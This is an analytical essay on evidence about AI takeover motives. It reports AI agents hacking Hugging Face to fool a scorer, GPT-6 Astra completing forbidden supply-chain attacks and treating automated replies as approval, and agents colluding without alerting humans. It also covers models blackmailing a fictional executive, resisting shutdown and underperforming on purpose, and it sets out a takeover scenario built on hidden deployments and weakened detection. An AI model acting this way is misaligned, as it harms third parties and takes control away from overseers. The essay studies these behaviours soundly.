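In Zero Energy, the model had won once it controlled the research systems. A real intruder would then have to keep control while the company's staff disconnected machines, changed passwords and restored backups, which nobody did in AISI's ranges. An intruder who wanted to control a country would also face armed forces and police, who would respond in ways the intruder could not rehearse for.

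The longer an operation lasts, the less likely it is to stay hidden. Suppose an intruder has a 1% chance of being discovered in a given network each day. Its chance of remaining undiscovered for a year is 0.99 to the power of 365, or about 2.6%. If it needs twenty such networks at once, it can expect a discovery about every five days, and defenders learn from each one what to look for in the other networks. An AI could come into the open once it was too strong to remove, but it would have to become that strong while still hidden.

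Control over computers is also different from control over the physical world. Somebody has to supply the AI's data centres with electricity and replace their broken parts, and having an administrator's password does not guarantee that anyone will do this work. An AI could pay or recruit people to do it, as Karnofsky suggests, but it would depend on them until it had robots that could replace them.

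Finally, many copies of the system would have to follow one plan for years while people tried to mislead them and set them against each other. AISI's tests cover hours of work by one agent with a fixed objective. METR found that the agents of early 2026 could not make even a small rogue deployment highly robust.

Persuasion could help with some of this, for example by winning over the people who guard a data centre. But getting an engineer to betray an employer is much harder than moving someone 13 points on a policy question. Hackenburg and colleagues studied volunteers who talked to a stranger, had no co-workers to consult and stood to lose at most £1. They point out that even a very persuasive AI has to reach its targets, and login and identity checks may prevent this. However, a takeover might require only a few people in the right jobs, and the AI could talk to them every day. Nobody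 knows whether repeated conversations would stop the effect from fading.

These obstacles are real, but we should be careful about relying on any one of them. In April, AISI said it could not be sure that Mythos Preview could attack well-defended systems. By December, two other models had broken into a network with much stronger protection, and Haigh noted that this network may have been more secure than many real ones. A thousand runs at GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost would total $168,000, so money would not be much of an obstacle either. The tests have not yet covered human defenders or lasting control, so they neither establish that AI could take over nor rule it out.

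### What a hack says about motive

Even a test that settled the question of means would leave the question of motive. Bayes' rule is the standard way to work out how much a piece of evidence should change our minds. For a hypothesis H and evidence E, it says that

P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) ÷ P(E).

P(H) is the *prior*, the probability we gave the hypothesis before seeing the evidence. P(E | H) is the *likelihood*, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. To get it, we multiply prior by likelihood for every hypothesis and add the results. The answer, P(H | E), is the *posterior*, the probability of the hypothesis now that we have seen the evidence.

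Suppose we have three hypotheses about a model's motives. We think there is a 1% chance that the model is takeover-seeking and a 30% chance that it is score-seeking, meaning that it pursues a high mark from whatever grades the current task, regardless of instructions or side effects. The remaining 69% is the chance that it is neither. The numbers in this example are invented.

In the first case, testers order the model to break into a network, and it does. A takeover-seeking model would probably obey to avoid suspicion, a score-seeking model would obey to get a high score, and an ordinary model would obey because it has learned to. If the hack is 90% likely under each hypothesis, it is also 90% likely overall, so the probability of takeover-seeking stays at 1% (0.9 × 0.01 ÷ 0.9). The other two probabilities do not change either.

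A hack's difficulty does not make it evidence of a motive to dominate. If models with and without that motive would each succeed only one time in a thousand, the likelihoods would still be equal and cancel out. The results from The Last Ones and Zero Energy, and the victories over champion debaters, are not evidence of that motive because people told the model what to do in each case.

If a model succeeds at a hack it was told to carry out, that could even count slightly against the idea that it seeks takeover, because a model with secret plans might fail on purpose to seem harmless to its developers. If a takeover-seeking model would succeed only 60% of the time, a success would lower the probability that the model seeks takeover from 1% to about 0.7%.

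Now suppose the model breaks into an outside company's network during an exercise, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026, even though its instructions forbid it. We might think a takeover-seeking model would do this 50% of the time, a score-seeking model 25% of the time, and a model seeking neither 1% of the time.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of the forbidden hack | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
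|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover-seeking | 1% | 50% | 0.50% | 6% |
| Score-seeking | 30% | 25% | 7.50% | 86% |
| Neither | 69% | 1% | 0.69% | 8% |

The products add up to 8.69%, and dividing each product by that total gives the posterior. Takeover-seeking is now almost six times as probable as before, so the forbidden hack is evidence for it. But the hack mainly supports the score-seeking hypothesis, which rises to 86% and involves a motive close to the task the model was doing.

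Score-seeking is still the more probable explanation, even though the hack was twice as likely under takeover-seeking. Score-seeking started out 30 times as probable, and a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 in favour of takeover-seeking reduces those odds to 15 to 1.

### How much depends on the numbers

The next table changes one assumption at a time. When the prior for takeover-seeking changes, the prior for "neither" changes by the same amount in the opposite direction. The figures are rounded.

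| Assumption | Takeover-seeking | Score-seeking | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 6% | 86% | 8% |
| Prior for takeover-seeking is 0.1% | 0.6% | 91% | 8% |
| Prior for takeover-seeking is 10% | 38% | 57% | 5% |
| Takeover-seeking predicts the hack at 100% | 11% | 82% | 8% |
| Takeover-seeking predicts the hack at 5% | 0.6% | 91% | 8% |
| "Neither" predicts the hack at 10% | 3% | 50% | 46% |
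| Score-seeking predicts the hack at 1% | 34% | 20% | 46% |

The conclusion depends heavily on the prior. Someone who started at 10%, perhaps because they accept MIRI's argument, would end up at 38% and might reasonably call for the model to be switched off. Someone who started at 0.1% would still be below 1%. The two could agree about what the hack showed and still disagree about the model because their priors differed. The case for a high or low prior has to come from something other than the hack, such as theory about what training produces.

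A clever takeover-seeking model might avoid crude, forbidden hacks because they would give it away. If it would hack this way only 5% of the time, seeing the hack makes takeover-seeking less probable. The hack makes takeover-seeking more probable only if a takeover-seeking model would do it more than about 8% of the time, which is the average rate under the other two hypotheses, weighted by their priors. A lower probability of takeover-seeking does not make the model safe, since a score-seeking model that breaks into companies is also dangerous.

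The 1% likelihood for "neither" is also easy to challenge. This group includes models that misread their instructions and models that want to finish the job whether or not anyone is grading it. If such models would commit the forbidden hack 10% of the time, the probability of takeover-seeking reaches only 3%.

In the last row, score-seeking no longer explains the hack well, perhaps because the model already had the top mark when it broke in. The probability of takeover-seeking therefore rises to 34%, with the same 1% prior. To learn about takeover-seeking, investigators should look for actions that would help with a takeover but not with the task.

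The 30% prior for score-seeking is invented, but there are good reasons to set it much higher than the prior for takeover-seeking. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. METR also found a lot of cheating, but knew of no egregious bid for long-term power outside artificial scenarios.

Five forbidden hacks by the same model on the same exercise are not five independent pieces of evidence. If something about the exercise leads score-seeking models to cheat, it will do so every time. So it would be a mistake to apply a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1 to each hack, which would multiply the odds by 32 and put takeover-seeking slightly ahead of score-seeking. We also don't know that the true ratio is 2 to 1. If the two motives predict the hack equally well, repeating the exercise would not help us tell them apart.

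### GPT-6 Astra's unrequested attacks

Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) describes a test of propensity that AISI published in September 2026. AISI gave GPT-6 Astra a simulated security test with the model's cyber classifiers (filters that block hacking) switched off. It then counted how often the model went beyond the test's scope and completed a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that other people rely on. Astra did so in 29.2% of runs, GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 in none.

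AISI then reworded the instructions to make clear that the test covered only a listed set of local systems. Astra still occasionally carried out complete attacks on simulated internet targets. Astra might originally have misunderstood the limits of the exercise, but the new wording made a misunderstanding much less likely.

Astra often asked for permission before attacking, which the two older models never did. An automated reply told it to use its best judgement, and it sometimes treated this as approval, even after noting in its reasoning that the reply was probably automated. Asking for permission is some evidence that Astra was not secretly working towards takeover, because a model with that motive would have little reason to draw attention to its attack. But it is not reassuring that Astra accepted approval that it thought probably didn't come from a person.

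The rates of 29.2% and 6.3% measure completed attacks, and a model has to be both willing and able to complete one. If Astra and Sol had each tried in 40% of runs, with Astra succeeding in 73% of its attempts and Sol in about 16%, the rates would have been the same even though the models were equally willing. AISI did find that Astra engaged in unsanctioned attack activities more often than the older models, which suggests that greater skill isn't the whole explanation. GPT-5.5 may have scored zero because it was unable to finish an attack, so its score doesn't prove good character.

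OpenAI, however, reported that in its own tests Astra was better than Sol at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. Both findings could be true, because a model could behave better than its predecessor in ordinary office work and worse in a hard security exercise. AISI also used information from earlier incidents to design its test, so it was looking at situations where rule-breaking was likely. The 29.2% is therefore a poor guide to how often Astra breaks rules in everyday use, particularly as OpenAI designed its standard safeguards to block this behaviour.

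AISI considers simulation awareness the main limitation of its results. If Astra noticed signs that its surroundings were artificial, it may have been more careful than it would be in the real world, in case people were watching, or less careful, because nobody could get hurt. The same doubt applies to the experiments in which models blackmail fictional people. The problem may also be getting worse, because GPT-6.2 Astra shows more signs of recognising evaluations than GPT-6 Astra, according to an OpenAI passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

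Models have also behaved this way on the real internet, not only in simulations. In an earlier incident, AISI ran a security challenge 122 times with several models and found that in 10 of the runs an agent had taken unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. There were 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off. This rate is weak evidence of how often Astra would do the same on the real internet.

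According to SecurityBrief UK, AISI attributed the behaviour to the agent's persistent pursuit of the objective it had been given. The Bayesian example favours this sort of motive, which would explain attacks on outsiders even if the agent had no wish to rule them. AISI could check this explanation for Astra as Ward and colleagues would, by repeating the test after giving the model the solution to the challenge. If the attack rate stayed close to 29.2%, the attacks would be much harder to explain by the task.

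## What the agents that attacked Hugging Face were after

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, though nobody had asked them to. The agents wrote out their reasoning as they worked, and outside researchers later read much of it. This makes the attack the best-documented case so far of an AI hack whose motive people have investigated.

The fullest account is *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). Wijk and Cotra work for METR, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation.

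### The test and the attack

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each task gives an agent a program and one known flaw in it. The agent must use that flaw to retrieve a piece of secret data called a flag and submit it as proof. Agents are told to use only that flaw and that they will fail if they get in any other way.

Many of the tasks were impossible. ExploitGym's developers estimate that in 30–40% of the programs, the specified flaw does not let anyone reach the flag. They included these tasks unintentionally, because it is often hard to know in advance whether a flaw is usable. According to ITWeb's *Self-sovereign AI agents*, OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model.

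OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents on these tasks from 7 July, intending each to work alone. Some had enough computing budget to run for days. On 8 July, an agent that had decided its task was impossible found a place where other agents would see its messages, and asked for ideas. By 13 July, about 1,200 agents had posted more than 70,000 messages and files there, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. Of the 533 agents already using this message board some hours before the attack began, over 90% took part.

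About 95% of the agents ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and nearly all the others on GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI reports that the agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### Why the agents joined

Wijk and colleagues found that the agents already had the answers to the test. Within hours of the first message, the agents had worked out how to calculate the flag for any task. Journalists had first reported, in Live Science's *No, OpenAI's models didn't go 'rogue' when they broke into Hugging Face* and Scientific American's *The real danger in OpenAI’s Hugging Face hack*, that the agents had gone looking for those answers.

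They held back from submitting it because the research paper on ExploitGym had led them to believe that a scorer would read each agent's transcript, the record of what it had done, and fail any agent that had not used the specified flaw. Agents that had already seen their calculated flag called themselves "poisoned" because the transcript would show that they had seen it.

So the agents set out to fool the scorer, which led them to attack Hugging Face. They hoped to find records there of other ExploitGym runs, which might show how the scorer worked. The investigators had an AI system label why 100 agents joined the attack in the busiest hour, and an agent could have more than one reason.

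| Reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| To learn about the scorer, see its source code or reach it directly | 97 |
| To find a solution or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| To get shared computing resources or login credentials | 66 |
| To explore in case something useful turned up | 44 |
| Another agent had assigned it the work | 25 |
| To reset the program it was supposed to break into | 25 |
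| To help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

About 60% of these agents were mainly after the scorer, and about 30% were mainly after solutions or other agents' records. Wijk and colleagues did not have time to check these labels carefully, and they found it hard to separate the two main reasons. Many agents had only a vague idea of how the attack would help. The agent that first got its own code running on Hugging Face's servers hoped that other agents' logs might contain something new, even if those agents had all failed.

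The agents recognised that the attack was out of bounds. One wrote, "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." Another acknowledged this and then reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

Ethical doubts occasionally changed what an agent did. One agent refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher and ask for access to a dataset, objecting that this would be social engineering (manipulating a person to get into a system). But the same agent gave the group working Hugging Face credentials.

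No agent warned a human, though a search of the transcripts found between three and six that considered it. One decided that reporting exposed credentials was not its task, and others saw no easy way to reach anyone.

OpenAI's scorer never read the transcripts, so the check the agents expected did not exist. An agent could have passed just by submitting the flag it had calculated. According to ITWeb, OpenAI found that none of this effort improved the agents' scores.

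### Would a guaranteed pass have stopped them?

Under Ward and colleagues' test of intent, we ask whether the agents would still have attacked if a pass had been guaranteed. OpenAI had accidentally set up part of this experiment. Any agent that knew its flag could have passed at any time, yet hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face.

The agents didn't know that a pass was available and thought they would fail, so a desire to pass still explains the attack well. The attack therefore doesn't show that they wanted more than a pass. The test of intent works only if the agent believes the guarantee.

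OpenAI could run this test properly by starting fresh copies of the model on the same tasks, telling them that the scorer checks only the flag, and letting them confirm it. An agent that wanted only to pass its own task would submit the flag and stop.

Some of the agents seem to have wanted the others to pass too. Wijk and colleagues describe experiments in which an agent risked ruining its own run so the others could learn about the scorer. One agent that still had a very large budget hesitated to end its run for such an experiment. Other agents urged it to go ahead, and it agreed, reasoning that as a poisoned agent it probably had little to lose.

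We can use invented numbers to see how this affects the test. Suppose that joining the attack raises an agent's chance of passing from 10% to 30%, and that of each of 100 other agents from 10% to 20%. A selfish agent values its own pass at 1 and the others' at nothing, so joining is worth 0.2 to it. A group-minded agent also values each other agent's pass at 0.05, so joining is worth 0.2 + (100 × 0.1 × 0.05) = 0.7 to it.

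| What is certain, whether or not the agent joins | Value of joining to the selfish agent | Value of joining to the group-minded agent |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.2 | 0.7 |
| Its own pass | 0 | 0.5 |
| A pass for every agent | 0 | 0 |

The selfish agent would have stopped once its own pass was guaranteed, but the group-minded agent would have kept going until everyone was sure to pass. By Ward and colleagues' rule for actions with several reasons, the group-minded agent intended both its own pass and the others'.

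It is hard to say how much the real agents cared about the group. Only 21 of the 100 agents in the sample gave helping the group as a reason, while 97 were interested in the scorer. The agent that invented one of the risky experiments called off its own version minutes before submitting, because the experiment might have kept it from passing. Training could also explain why the agents helped each other. One researcher pointed out that OpenAI had trained them to collaborate in certain cases, so they may have treated requests from other agents as instructions.

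Nobody has tested whether the agents would keep attacking if every one of them was sure to pass. If they did, we would need a motive other than marks to explain it. The agent that organised much of the cheating seems to have lost interest in Hugging Face when its helpers found no connection to the ExploitGym programs, which suggests that the attack was a means to an end. Activity also fell when the attack revealed nothing useful about the scorer, but this is weaker evidence because a large share of the agents stopped running at about the same time, for unknown reasons.

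Other findings give the argument for takeover some support. Two thirds of the sample wanted shared resources or credentials, and some agents reasoned that general-purpose capabilities would be useful to their peers. This is a small example of the instrumental goals that the thesis of instrumental convergence predicts. The project also outlasted individual agents. The agent that started the message board passed its notes to a newcomer with the same task and a much larger budget, and the newcomer took over the research. This continuity goes some way towards the persistence that the argument requires, although every agent was still working on the same test.

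ITWeb reports that after Hugging Face shut the agents out on 13 July, the agents returned to OpenAI's own systems and continued there until 19 July. Wijk and colleagues did not investigate those six days, and we know much less about what the agents were trying to achieve then.

### The limits of the investigation

Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. They had about 1,300 transcripts, most far too long for a person to read, and left much of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. It often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript it was reading. For example, when an agent submitted malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, GPT-5.6 Sol's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The investigators did not catch the model lying to them, but they are not confident that they would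 have noticed.

They also couldn't run any experiments on the main model, including the test with a guaranteed pass, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted the model after the incident.

OpenAI limited the investigation to seven questions and to events up to 13 July. The investigators did not examine how training had produced the behaviour, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, or whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. The last of these matters most for the question of whether AI will seek to dominate. The agents were willing to break into a company to pass a test, and one of them objected to tricking a person by email, but we don't know what most of them would have done if the easiest way to pass had involved blackmail or physical danger.

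OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the published findings. Wijk and colleagues say that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they note it. They say they worried that a company might not invite investigators back, and that this influenced some of their drafting decisions, but they stand by their conclusions. Some readers have objected that an investigation on these terms should not be called independent. That objection is fair, but the findings are unflattering to OpenAI.

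Nearly everything we know about the agents' motive comes from their chains of thought, which might not be honest. At least 20% of the agents showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts, but the investigators found no sign that they tried to doctor their reasoning to fool the scorer. The agents seem to have assumed that the scorer would not look at it. This makes their chains of thought more believable in this case, because an agent that doesn't expect anyone to read its reasoning has little reason to disguise its aims there.

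### A task pursued too far

Several security experts concluded that the agents had no agenda of their own. Oli Buckley, a professor of cybersecurity, told Live Science that the incident was like asking a dog to fetch a ball and leaving the garden gate open. If the easiest ball to find is in the park, the dog will go there. On this view, OpenAI was at fault for rewarding success, relaxing the safeguards and underestimating what the models would find.

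The investigators' findings partly support this. The agents did want something close to the task they had been given, and there is no sign that they had a grudge against Hugging Face or any plans for it. But agents repeatedly wrote that Hugging Face was off limits, whereas the dog doesn't know that the park is. Alan Woodward, another cybersecurity professor, told Scientific American that the system "was asked to do something, and it did it". He overlooks the instructions, which ruled out every method except the specified flaw. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, said in the same article that hacking another company was plainly not an acceptable way to do the task. OpenAI has accepted this point, and its *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the models' actions as misaligned with the goals of their tasks.

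Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* grants that the AI was pursuing its task but says this is not reassuring. In the best-known thought experiment about misalignment, an AI told to make as many paperclips as possible turns the whole world into paperclips, and it too is pursuing its task. The essay argues that training agents on long tasks such as coding and hacking, as companies now do, teaches them to want success at the task and whatever has helped them succeed before.

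This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a system is safe as long as its goal came from its task. The comparison with paperclips is weaker, because a paperclip-maker can always use more resources to make another paperclip, while an ExploitGym task ends in a pass or a fail. Even 1,200 agents working together would run out of things to do once they had all passed.

Whether the agent knew that its target was real and off limits also matters in cases involving Anthropic's models. SC Media's *AI agents breach production systems, spread malware in major exploits* describes a test in which an agent running on Claude Mythos 5 was following setup instructions that mentioned a software package that did not exist. The agent published a malicious package in its place on a public registry. The package ran on 15 real systems in about an hour, and the agent used credentials from one of them to enter a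 security company's infrastructure. It may have thought that the testers had planted the missing package as a weakness and that the machines installing the replacement were simulated. In that case, it attacked real companies by mistake, and telling it that the registry was real should have been enough to stop it. If it knew that the machines belonged to outsiders, it behaved much more like the OpenAI agents.

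Astral Codex Ten recounts an earlier Anthropic case with better evidence of what the model knew. Claude Mythos came across the answers to a test on a badly configured machine. A tool Anthropic was using to translate the model's internal activity into words showed Mythos thinking about how to cover its tracks, so it evidently understood that its testers would object. But it had taken an answer key, which is much less serious than breaking into another company.

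### Score-seeking and scheming

Before the investigators published their findings, other researchers at Redwood had said that the attack looked like score-seeking, not scheming, in which a system hides misaligned goals from its developers to pursue a long-run aim. A schemer would have had little to gain from a noisy attack on a well-known company for the sake of one test, and a lot to lose if OpenAI investigated.

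Most of the later evidence fits the diagnosis of score-seeking. The agents thought constantly about the scorer, and Wijk and colleagues found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive people. The diagnosis predicted the agents' self-sacrifice less well. A simple score-seeker cares about its own score, so it should not sacrifice its run to help an agent it didn't know. The Redwood researchers had allowed that score-seekers might collude, for instance because developers had trained them to cooperate. "Score-seeking on behalf of a group" may be the best short description of what happened.

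The difference matters because AI companies use models to monitor other models. A selfish score-seeker should make a decent monitor if the company rewards it for reporting misconduct, since it gains nothing by protecting the culprit, but a group-minded model might keep quiet. No agent alerted a human in July, which is a bad sign but not a direct test, because nobody had asked these agents to monitor others or offered to reward them for it.

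The Redwood researchers find score-seeking somewhat less worrying than scheming. They expect score-seekers to be less interested in sabotaging safety research, and to keep causing visible incidents because they care little about getting caught afterwards. But the researchers fear that training against the incidents developers notice will leave the kinds of misalignment developers can't see. They also think a sufficiently capable score-seeker would eventually take over to secure its score.

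### The argument from new strategies

The same researchers think the attack should make us more worried about takeover even if the agents had no interest in it, because it weakens one reason for optimism. The optimistic argument is that training rewards certain kinds of behaviour, so we might expect a system to develop habits and stick to them. Taking over the world would be nothing like what it did in training, so the system might never seriously pursue it, even if takeover were the best way to reach its goal.

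The Redwood researchers guess that OpenAI's training never rewarded an agent for breaking into an outside company to cheat. If so, the agents did something new, against OpenAI's wishes, because they thought it would get them a better score. A system that will do this might also take over if that were the way to get what it wanted.

The strength of this argument depends on how new the strategy was. OpenAI later disclosed that agents had been leaving one another messages during training since May. On 13 May, an agent that needed a missing file searched Hugging Face for it, using a credential that a user had accidentally exposed. On 26 May, other agents used exposed credentials to create a repository on the site. The research model behind most of the July attack had trained during this period. If some of these runs earned a reward, the attack partly extended what the model had already learned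 to do. It still went much further, since hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face's own servers.

Suppose we start with a 50% probability that AI systems avoid unfamiliar strategies. We might give the attack a 10% chance of happening if they do and a 50% chance if they don't. The attack then lowers the probability that they avoid unfamiliar strategies to about 17%. But if the events of May had made this kind of attack fairly familiar, it might have had a 40% chance of happening even among systems that avoid unfamiliar strategies, and that probability would fall only to 44%. The figures are invented, but they show why it would be useful to know which of the May actions OpenAI's training had rewarded.

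The step from this attack to a takeover is also much larger than the step from training to this attack. The agents were taking a hacking test and hacked something else. The Redwood researchers acknowledge that these may not have been very different kinds of activity, and that it is unclear how much more harm the agents would have done for a higher score. So the attack is good evidence that novelty alone won't stop a system from breaking rules in a field it knows well. It is much weaker evidence that a system would do something unlike any of its tasks, such as seizing control of an army.

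### Cotra's warning

Cotra, one of the three investigators, draws the most alarming conclusion. She compares the attack with the cheating typical six months earlier, when a single agent might edit the tests its code had to pass. She personally feels that the attack is more than halfway from there to a full AI takeover, which she expects would begin with agents taking control of the AI company.

In the takeover she has in mind, agents first set up a hidden rogue deployment inside the company and weaken the systems meant to detect it. They then bring newer and more capable models into the group as the company develops them. The company hands over more and more of its work to these models, until the group effectively controls how future AI is built. By then, governments and armies may depend on the same systems. In August 2026, she thought frontier agents would probably be capable of the first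 step within six months, but she was not predicting a takeover in that time.

"More than halfway" is hard to assess because there is no agreed scale for measuring it. The jump she describes was mostly in how many agents took part, how well they worked together and how ambitious their cheating was. None of these is a wish to control people, and the agents were still trying to pass ExploitGym.

Cooperation does matter to whether AI systems could dominate, though. To calculate that they could defeat humanity, Karnofsky had to assume that the copies would work together against people. In July, hundreds of copies worked together for days against the wishes of the company running them, without anyone arranging it. They didn't always cooperate well, as some ignored one another's requests to wait, and one gave the others about 40 seconds to object to a risky plan before going ahead. Even so, it would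 now be unwise to rely on copies of a model failing to cooperate.

Cotra also worries that there may not be another warning as clear as this one. The July agents worked hard to deceive a scorer they imagined was reading their transcripts, but made very little effort to deceive people. She thinks they could easily have done the reverse if people had been the obstacle to passing. If she is right, the rarity of attempts to deceive humans is better evidence of who the agents thought was scoring them than of any reluctance to deceive us.

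## Experiments on blackmail and resistance to shutdown

Wijk and colleagues could not run the attack again, so they had to infer the agents' motives from transcripts. Laboratory researchers can repeat a situation hundreds of times, change one feature and see whether the behaviour changes too. Two experiments from 2025 seemed to show AI systems trying to preserve themselves. In one, models blackmailed a fictional executive who was about to shut them down, and in the other, models got round a script that would have switched them off.

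### Changing one feature at a time

Ward and colleagues' test of intent varies whether an outcome is guaranteed. Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues (2026) use a similar comparison in *Propensity Inference* to separate two possible motives. They imagine a retrained model that interferes with its own shutdown less often than before. The model might care less about staying in operation, or it might have become more reluctant to tamper with anything people have set up. Researchers could tell these apart by comparing how often the model interferes when doing so could keep it running and when it could not.

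Another method is to swap the model's role. *Existential Indifference* (2026) describes a benchmark in which a model decides whether to upgrade software. In one version the model is the system already in use, and in the other it is the proposed replacement. If the model objects to the cost of switching only when it would be replaced, the cost is probably not its real reason for objecting.

### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

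Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* study (2025) placed models inside a fictional company. As Palat describes it in *Did internet's 'evil AI' stories shape Claude’s blackmail behaviour?*, Claude Opus 4 had access to the email system of a company called Summit Bridge and instructions to weigh the long-term consequences of its actions. The emails revealed that the model would soon go offline, and that Kyle Johnson, the executive responsible for the shutdown, was having an affair. In most runs, the model threatened to expose him.

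Anthropic tested 16 models from several companies. Newsmax's *Popular AI Models Will Blackmail Humans in Up to 96% of Scenarios* (2025) gives blackmail rates of 96% for Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, 80% for OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta, and 79% for DeepSeek-R1. In a more extreme scenario, most of the models would cancel an emergency alert and let the executive die. The researchers acknowledged that they had "forced models into binary choices between failure and harm", and that real jobs usually offer other options.

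A model might resort to blackmail because it wants to survive, or because it cannot achieve the goal in its instructions once it is offline. It might also be continuing a story in the obvious way, since an AI facing shutdown that discovers an affair resembles the start of a thriller.

Anthropic now favours something like the last explanation. Its paper *Teaching Claude why* (2026) concludes that the behaviour came mainly from pre-training, the early stage in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Later safety training consisted mostly of ordinary chat and failed to remove the behaviour. According to a statement that Palat quotes, the company believes the original source was internet text portraying AI as evil and keen to preserve itself.

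Some evidence suggests that fiction about evil robots contributed to the blackmail. Anthropic trained a model on documents about the character it wants Claude to have and on stories about AIs behaving well, and the model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. We would expect this if fiction had shaped the behaviour. But the documents also taught the model Anthropic's principles, so the result does not show that fiction about evil robots was the cause. To show that, Anthropic would have to train a model without such fiction.

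### Maths problems and an off switch

*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) summarises shutdown experiments by Schlatter and colleagues at Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation. They gave 13 models a series of maths problems, and the models had to run a command to fetch each new one. Partway through, a message warned that the next use of the command would trigger a script to shut the model down. Palisade counted a model as resisting if it still answered later problems. The three most capable models, OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4, resisted in 88–95% of runs.

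Palisade then told the models to comply with shutdown requests. Resistance fell to 0% in GPT-5 and 2% in o3, but only to 72% in Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 67% when Palisade made it clear that the model should allow the shutdown even if this interfered with its task. It fell to 2% only when Palisade said that the shutdown instruction took priority over "literally any other instruction".

Rajamanoharan and Nanda suspected that the models were confused about which instruction to follow. In Google DeepMind's *Self-preservation or Instruction Ambiguity?* (2025), they rebuilt the test for Gemini 2.5 Pro and ran each version 1,000 times.

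| Version of the test | Runs in which Gemini complied at once |
|---|---|
| Shutdown warning arrives partway through the problems | 7% |
| Instructions also say in advance to allow a shutdown | 84% |
| Instructions say that shutdown takes priority over everything else | 100% |
| Same priority, but the model will also be wiped and replaced | 100% |
| Original instructions, but shutdown comes after the model has submitted its answers | 100% |

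The 7% is not directly comparable with Palisade's figures because Rajamanoharan and Nanda counted anything other than immediate compliance as a failure, including looking around the files or trying to submit the answers early.

The last row is the most informative about motive. Gemini complied once it had submitted its answers, when a shutdown could no longer spoil its work but would still switch the machine off. A model that valued its own survival would have had as much reason to resist as before. By Ward and colleagues' test of intent, the resistance was a means of finishing the task. OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini also complied every time in this version, and in both versions that gave shutdown priority, over 500 runs each.

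A model that never resists in 1,000 runs may still do so on rare occasions. If a model resisted in 0.3% of runs, there would be about a 5% chance of seeing no resistance in 1,000. Google DeepMind's researchers accept that resistance might reappear in a larger sample or a different version of the test. They also accept that the models might have a mild preference for staying on, which clear instructions override.

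In the original test, Gemini's output raised the possibility that the shutdown warning was part of a puzzle in 33% of the runs where it failed to comply. When the instructions told it in advance to allow a shutdown, there were far fewer failures, but the figure rose to 89% of them. One of the researchers compared Gemini to an escape-room player who is told that picking up the key will end the game. The player may well assume that the real challenge is to get the key without ending the game.

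### The dispute over the results

Palisade's researchers agree that the models were largely trying to finish the task, and say they never claimed to have found a survival drive. They disagree about how far clear instructions solve the problem, since their own did not eliminate resistance in every model. In Google DeepMind's version of the test, Palisade's wording worked less well than DeepMind's. DeepMind's wording also told the model to keep running the command, because it had sometimes done nothing, believing that this was how to comply. DeepMind did not test Grok 4, which had been the hardest model to persuade.

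Thorstad doubts that we can learn much about catastrophe from Palisade's results. Nobody would have come to harm if the models had carried on doing maths, the study covered only one task, and most of the persistent resistance came from Grok 4. These are fair limits on the conclusion. But the three most capable models all resisted strongly before they were explicitly told to allow the shutdown, and we can't assume that developers will always think to tell them.

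*The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026) reports that Palisade tested a robot in December 2025 and again saw some resistance to shutdown. This suggests that the behaviour is not confined to maths problems on a simulated computer. To learn the motive, we would again need to know whether the robot resisted after finishing its task.

One commenter on the Google DeepMind post argued that resisting shutdown to finish a task is exactly what people should worry about. An AI that can see why staying on would help with maths can see why it would help with almost anything else. Developers can use explicit instructions to block one undesirable strategy at a time, but they can't list every such strategy in advance.

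One of the researchers replied that a goal a model takes from its current instructions is importantly different from a goal it carries into every situation. If its goals come from its instructions, its operators can add limits and specify that the limits come first. The commenter thought this would give little protection, because each new copy could work out again that staying on was useful.

Much depends on whether models will keep obeying limits written in plain language as developers train them on longer and harder tasks. Many of the agents that attacked Hugging Face wrote that the company was off limits and attacked it anyway, which gives some reason for doubt. But nobody had told those agents that respecting the limits mattered more than passing the test, whereas Rajamanoharan and Nanda told Gemini that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing its task.

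Confusion about what the user wants can look like self-preservation in other tests too. *How to design environments for understanding model motives* (2026) describes an arithmetic test in which a model reads that if it scores above 50%, its developers will withhold it from use and make it unlearn things. DeepSeek R1 scored 50% or less in about 60% of runs, although it could get nearly full marks. Its reasoning showed that it often thought the user wanted a low score. After the researchers clarified the instructions, R1's rate fell to about 4% and o3's fell from 32% to zero.

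This is good evidence that R1 was confused, but the researchers also made the document longer and moved the threat to a less prominent place, so some of the fall might have occurred because the model gave the threat less attention.

### Lessons from the ape-language studies

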